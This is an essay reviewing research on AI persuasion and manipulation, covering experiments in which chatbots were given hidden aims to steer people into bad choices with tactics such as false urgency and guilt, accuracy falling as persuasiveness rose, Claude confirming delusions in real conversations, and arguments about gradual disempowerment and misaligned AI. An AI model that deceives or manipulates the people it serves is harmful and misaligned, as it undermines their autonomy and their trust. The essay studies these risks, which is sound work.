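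Tailoring arguments to the individual had the smallest effect, although fears about AI persuasion often centre on it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's age, politics and explanation of their views, and this never increased persuasion by as much as one point. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is dangerous mainly because it finds each person's weaknesses. But the evidence comes from political arguments, and a video app that learns when someone is too tired to stop watching exploits a different kind of weakness.

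Models were more persuasive when they used facts than when they told stories or appealed to people's moral values, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This resembles rational persuasion, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other strategies.

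When every setting was chosen for maximum effect, the models moved people by about 16 points. In these conversations they made 22 factual claims each time, more than almost anyone would check, and 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false or doubtful claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. So an honest chatbot might persuade nearly as well, and a company that trains a chatbot to persuade may make it less accurate without wanting to.

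People can do this too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and finds AI more persuasive. The contest was in writing, which suits a system that can produce a page of facts in seconds. For most people, AI's availability may matter more than its skill. A champion debater is unlikely to ring the pensioner about planning policy, but a campaign could have a chatbot write to everyone in her town.

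### Hidden aims

Unlike the chatbots in these political experiments, some of those that Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* were given a harmful goal. In the study, 233 people rated four ways of handling an imaginary purchase or an emotional problem such as a conflict. One option was good and three were bad. Participants then discussed the choice with a neutral assistant, one that secretly promoted a bad option, or one that did this and also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

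In the emotional cases, 42% of decisions shifted to a bad option after a conversation with an assistant that had a hidden aim, compared with 13% after a neutral one. For purchases, about 60% did, compared with 28% or 36% (the paper gives both). The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates. Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful.

The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice and people had little reason to think hard. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) put small sums at stake. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and could then give up part of a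 bonus of a few pounds or less, for instance to invest it in the fund they had chosen.

A third of participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but that the researchers had told to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of this model's replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive.

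Both versions changed people's minds about policy more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version did not do significantly better than the other. On investments, it was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. Results on supplements were mixed, and the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

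Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not reliably predict how much it influences people. A company therefore can't show that its chatbot is harmless by pointing out that it rarely guilt-trips users. Together with Sabour and colleagues' results, this suggests looking first at what a system has been set up to achieve. For example, a model set up to earn commissions may do most of its harm by choosing which true facts to mention.

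### Writing with a biased assistant

People may find influence harder to notice when the words appear to be their own. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one answer. Their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that answer.

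Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later tested the same idea with over 2,500 people and other social issues. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and they moved more than when people only read similar suggestions. Most people didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

These experiments can't show how long the change lasts, and the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. Still, the assistants influenced people in a way that advertisements don't, by suggesting words for them to use as their own. If the pensioner accepts three suggested phrases in a letter to the council, she may come to hold the opinion they express partly because she signed the letter.

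### Reasons to expect smaller effects

There are good reasons to doubt that these effects would be as strong outside an experiment. One is that they fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. A ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points, which is less alarming but still a lot to remain a month after one nine-minute chat.

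Researchers also pay people to take part. Outside a study, someone who isn't interested in planning policy can close the chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Their participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges when two would have earned them the fee, which suggests they were at least somewhat interested. But they had already agreed to spend the time on a survey.

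Study participants heard from one chatbot, whereas voters hear from rival parties, newspapers and family. If both sides in a campaign use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. That is less likely if one side can afford far more conversations, or if most people use the same two or three assistants and those lean the same way.

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, some of the resulting changes in belief are for the better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which talking to a language model made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Treating every change of mind as a loss of autonomy would include these cases.

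All four points apply more strongly to political beliefs than to purchases. A change of opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote, but a nudge towards the more expensive hotel has to last only until the pensioner presses "book". She will keep talking without being paid, because she wants a hotel. She may not hear from a competing adviser, and the assistant can leave out the information that would have changed her mind. However, the book experiment was only a single session about a cheap product, and people might become warier after a few bad purchases, or when several hundred pounds are at stake.

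### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments show what chatbots can do when told to steer people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really hers or acts against her own values. They could rarely see what happened to people afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure each conversation's potential for disempowerment. Another version of Claude did the rating so that no researcher read the conversations.

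| What might be distorted | A severe case | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly leaves moral questions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 50 |

The rates come partly from Anthropic's own summary of the research, which stresses that users mostly brought this about themselves. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude answered when it could have asked what mattered to them. In some of the worst conversations, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. In others, it wrote messages to partners and family members that users sent and then regretted, and a theme in their comments was "it wasn't me".

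That complaint is close to what philosophers mean by a loss of autonomy, but nobody in these cases had a hidden aim. If the pensioner asked Claude whether her sister was toxic, and it said yes and drafted a cold letter, it would have steered her without anyone intending it. Most of the definitions of manipulation would not cover this, which suggests that a law against manipulation will miss part of the problem.

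Sharma and colleagues also examined over half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore learn about some of the actions people regret, but very little about the false beliefs they adopt.

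Such conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but people may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or users with other complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the model improved. The study covers one company's product, and some of the researchers work for that company. The automatic rater is also approximate. It came within one level of a human's judgement over 95% of the time, but it could still rate a moderate case as severe.

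### How much a rare harm adds up to

One conversation in 1,300 sounds like very little, and for most users it is. But Sharma and colleagues point out what happens at the scale of a popular chatbot. If people have 100 million conversations with it a day, then

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

of them have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Over a year that comes to nearly 28 million conversations. It doesn't follow that they affect 28 million people. If each person affected has one such conversation a week, there are about half a million of them.

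These figures measure how common the conversations are, but not how much harm they do. If one in twenty of the 76,000 daily conversations left a person with a delusion that led them to lose a job or a marriage, there would be 3,800 grave cases a day. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be fewer than one a day, and almost all of the conversations would involve people who dismissed a silly answer. The study's findings are consistent with either rate. It found signs in about one conversation in 2,100 that a user had adopted a distorted belief, but it couldn't establish whether the user would have reached the same belief on an internet forum or with a friend who always agreed with them.

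Benefits also add up at this scale. In the same 100 million conversations, chatbots have talked some people out of false beliefs and persuaded others to see a doctor, but nobody has counted these cases in the same way.

The risk also varies with the topic and the user's state of mind. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Rates were higher still among people in distress. The pensioner may ask a chatbot about roses and train times for years without coming to any harm, but be at greater risk when she asks about her sister after a quarrel.

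## Is any of this new?

Some readers may find these concerns overblown. People wasted evenings long before recommender systems existed, few people have ever understood their insurance policies, and letting agents have long pushed the flats that earn them the most. Earlier generations also feared their own inventions, and those fears now look silly.

An old harm can still get worse, as burglary would if someone invented a key that opened every door. So the age of these harms matters only if AI merely replaces their earlier causes. The poor record of past alarms is a separate reason to doubt AI's critics, and it would apply even if AI were unlike anything before it.

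### Alarms from Plato to television

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who presents writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, and that they will read so much without a teacher that they seem wise while knowing little. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions about what it means.

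In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing makes people seem wise when they aren't, and that a text can't answer questions. Critics of chatbots now make a complaint much like the first. The second doesn't apply to chatbots, which will answer as many questions as a user asks.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben collects later examples. In the 18th century people worried about reading mania. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. His work helped bring in laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem. People later had similar worries about television,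 video games and social media.

Orben thinks these panics follow a cycle. A new technology becomes popular, and people connect it with whatever already worries them about the young. Politicians take up the issue and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new one harms children. Before they get much further, a newer technology arrives and everybody turns to that instead.

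Orben accepts that some fears about new technology may be justified. She thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, if nobody has yet. On her account, panics usually end because people find something else to worry about, so the end of a panic doesn't show that the fear was mistaken. The list of past panics also leaves out warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about cigarettes.

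In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher gives two reasons why Socrates's mistake about writing doesn't refute today's critics of AI. First, writing and AI may affect thinking differently, so each needs its own assessment. Second, Socrates looks foolish only because we now know what writing made possible, and nobody yet knows what AI assistants will make possible. Socrates may have been right that writing would weaken memory, since few people can now recite a long poem, but he missed how much people would gain from it. His case is therefore a reason to look hard for AI's benefits, but we can't use it to predict how large they will be.

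Past panics should make us much more doubtful of correlations than of randomised experiments. Preston found that children who consumed more crime drama were more nervous and slept worse, and much of the research on short videos reports the same kind of correlation. Orben advises researchers to study whatever sets a new technology apart instead of the technology as a whole. Switching X's ranking on for some users and not others follows that advice, but blocking all mobile internet for two weeks doesn't.

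### Compared with what?

Critics can also go wrong by comparing AI with a life free of influence, which nobody leads. In his 2019 chapter, Danaher imagines a sceptic who calls algorithmic tools an old wolf in new clothing. People grow up in factions they never chose, and others have been promoting ideologies to them for centuries. Critics should therefore compare AI with the influences people would face without it.

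Danaher draws here on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who warn against status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Someone with this bias lists the risks of a new technology and forgets those of the existing arrangement. Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test. If a critic says that relying more on software for her choices would make the pensioner worse off, we should ask whether relying on it less would make her better off. If the critic says it wouldn't, he needs to explain why the present amount is right.

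Without an assistant, the pensioner would probably use a letting agent to find a flat. An honest agent might have only twelve of the town's 300 flats on his books. The assistant favours landlords who pay commission, but it searches all 300 flats and applies her conditions before it adds its fifteen points, so she may well get a better flat by using it. Software can also free people from older influences, such as habits and inherited beliefs. Danaher mentions that people start to question these once an app shows them information about their own behaviour.

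Status quo bias can also favour AI. Ranked feeds are now part of the status quo, so a person who dismisses concerns about them because people have always been distracted may be showing the same bias. A fair comparison also includes better software, such as an assistant that searches all 300 flats and takes no commission.

### Speed, power and personalisation

To answer the sceptic, Danaher considers three ways algorithmic tools might differ from older influences in their effects, not just in how they work.

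He accepts that their scope, scale and speed are new. People are used to interference from other people, who act at human speed, so they can often spot it and respond before it changes form. A customer who has met the same pushy salesman twice knows what to expect the third time. But if software keeps adjusting its approach, as in hypernudging, she may still be learning to resist one tactic when it switches to another. This is plausible, but the persuasion experiments mostly tested a single conversation, so they can't show whether constant adjustment wears down resistance.

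Danaher is less convinced that the concentration of power is new. The Catholic Church once shaped many Europeans' daily choices throughout their lives, with rules about which days they could eat meat and which cousins they could marry. Modern Europeans' choices come from many more competing sources, even if algorithms arrange a lot of them. He grants, though, that a few companies' control over large parts of people's digital lives may increase inequalities of wealth and political power.

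That comparison shows that companies' power over daily life has precedents, but not that it is harmless. Many people would call the medieval Church's hold a grave loss of autonomy. The pensioner's realistic alternative is also closer to her own life in 2000 than to a peasant's in 1300, and a single company may have more say over what she reads now than any company did in 2000. The Church's rules were at least public, so a villager who resented fasting on Fridays knew that his neighbours had to fast too.

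Danaher can't decide whether the difference in personalisation is good or bad. A tool that adapts to someone's considered preferences would seem to support her autonomy, but he suspects that most tools adapt to her impulses. He also takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that when software treats people individually, they lose the solidarity that comes from having a common master. But he notes that claims about personalisation can be exaggerated, because most tools rely on statistical patterns in data about large numbers of people. Later evidence supports his caution, at least for political persuasion, where tailoring arguments to the individual made very little difference.

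### If culture no longer needs people

Danaher's three candidates all concern what software does to its users. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to think the past is a poor guide. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because these systems couldn't run without people. A state that needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

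Culture depended on people in a similar way. A belief or custom could spread by exploiting its followers, but if it harmed them too much, their community tended to lose out to others and the belief or custom disappeared with it. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to write and read them. AI systems could in time create, select and pass on ideas without human help, so an idea might survive even if it ruined the people who held it. They could also do this faster than people develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, such as many people's wariness of spam today.

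If they are right, a safeguard that AI could remove may have kept earlier alarms from coming true. Much of their argument is about wages, but the part about culture would still matter if everyone had a good income. They also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while people lost influence over its direction.

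*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts the point about culture but doubts the conclusion. It argues that people will still own most of the wealth, so they will decide which books, films and ideas find buyers. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are doing well. For everyone to lose influence, AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims other than those of the people they serve. Otherwise power would end up with a small group, which is a more familiar danger. Because the change would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared.

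Copying successful people works only when others can see who is doing badly. The pensioner will notice that a friend who scrolls until three in the morning looks exhausted, but a friend who has picked up a false belief from a chatbot may seem perfectly content. Buyers' choices are also a weaker check than they seem because, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, culture shapes what people want. On waiting until problems appear, Orben cites David Collingridge's 1980 warning that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, so much else has adjusted to it that changing it is slow and expensive.

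*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that laws and property rights protect a weaker party only while the stronger one gains enough from cooperating or would lose enough by fighting. They might therefore not protect people if nothing needed their participation. This reasoning applies to an AI that has aims of its own and wants what people have, which is very different from a video feed.

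Today's feeds still need people, because advertisers pay to reach human viewers. But this dependence protects people only in the ways that serve the system. An army needs healthy recruits, so a government that wants one has a reason to care about children's diets. A video app funded by advertising needs a pensioner to be awake and watching, but she can be both while lonely. This weakness in the old safeguard already exists, whether or not the larger forecast proves right.

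### What it costs to opt out

The sister may say that anyone who dislikes these influences can refuse them, whether or not the influences are new. Danaher has some sympathy with this. He complains that writers on algorithms often treat people as helpless victims of technological overlords, and admits he has leaned that way himself. People have a good deal of choice about which assistants and fitness apps they use, and he thinks encouraging an attitude of "helplessness" is itself bad for autonomy.

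Janet Vertesi, a sociologist of technology, tried to hide her pregnancy from marketers for nine months to see if she could. Her attempt shows how burdensome it can be to refuse tracking. Vertesi (2014) explains in *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data* that marketers value pregnant women because they are about to form new shopping habits. By one report she cites, knowing of one pregnancy can be worth as much to them as knowing basic details, such as age and sex, about 200 people.

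She asked friends and relatives to post nothing about the pregnancy. She looked up baby names through Tor, a browser that hides where its users are, and bought everything from vitamins to maternity clothes with cash. For online shopping, she set up a new Amazon account with an email address on a private server, had parcels sent to a locker and paid with gift cards bought with cash. An uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message, not realising that a private message could give her away, so she deleted the conversation and unfriended him.

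Danaher writes that Vertesi's behaviour was eventually "flagged as potentially criminal". In Vertesi's own account, her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair and saw a sign saying that the shop had to report excessive purchases to the authorities. She doesn't say that anyone reported them, only that her precautions, taken together, looked like those of a criminal. She concludes that people can't simply "vote with their feet" when leaving is so hard. Even so, she told Marketplace (2014) that she wouldn't recommend the experiment to others, and that people should think about where they want their data to go rather than give up social networks and online shopping.

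Vertesi's task was unusually hard because she wanted to keep using these services while hiding one fact from all of them. Deleting a video app is far easier, and people who left Facebook for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. Leaving is harder for a student whose friends make all their plans on TikTok, since she is caught in a collective trap. A driver who refuses her insurer's tracking app may pay more for insurance, and she can't opt out of the pricing model if she wants to drive legally. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to become harder in more areas of life. They suggest that people may one day need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts.

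How hard it is to refuse algorithmic tools depends partly on the law. Danaher discusses a "right to be off", which Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger propose so that people can live without having such tools forced on them. Danaher doubts that competition alone will protect autonomy, because companies funded by advertising depend on influencing their users. Such a right might require the pensioner's insurer to offer a price without tracking, though drivers who refused tracking might still pay more unless the law also limited the difference.

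### Which parts are old

People had trouble switching off long before AI. A child in 1941 may have found it as hard to turn off a radio serial as the pensioner finds it to leave her feed. But the serial ended at a set time, and the broadcaster couldn't tell whether the child was still listening. A feed never has to end, and it uses how long she watches to choose what comes next. A companion app can also answer when a user says goodbye. Researchers haven't yet measured how much adapting to the individual in these ways adds to the harm.

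People have always depended on things they couldn't explain, like Weber's streetcar passenger, and have always let skills lapse when tools made them unnecessary. It is newer for a company to set someone's premium with a model that its own engineers can't sum up in a few reasons. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a partial precedent in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer worked through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. But people had devised the 1976 argument and knew why checking those cases would prove the theorem. It is also new that readers can question an explanation until they follow it.

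Commissions, flattery and one-sided advice are old, and so are institutions that reach into most of a person's day. But software can now steer the pensioner and her sister in different directions, adjust its methods before either of them notices, and do the same to millions of other people. It can also do this without anyone choosing the method. The pensioner can ask a letting agent which landlords pay him, but if a video app has learned to show burglaries to anxious viewers, perhaps nobody at the company knows.
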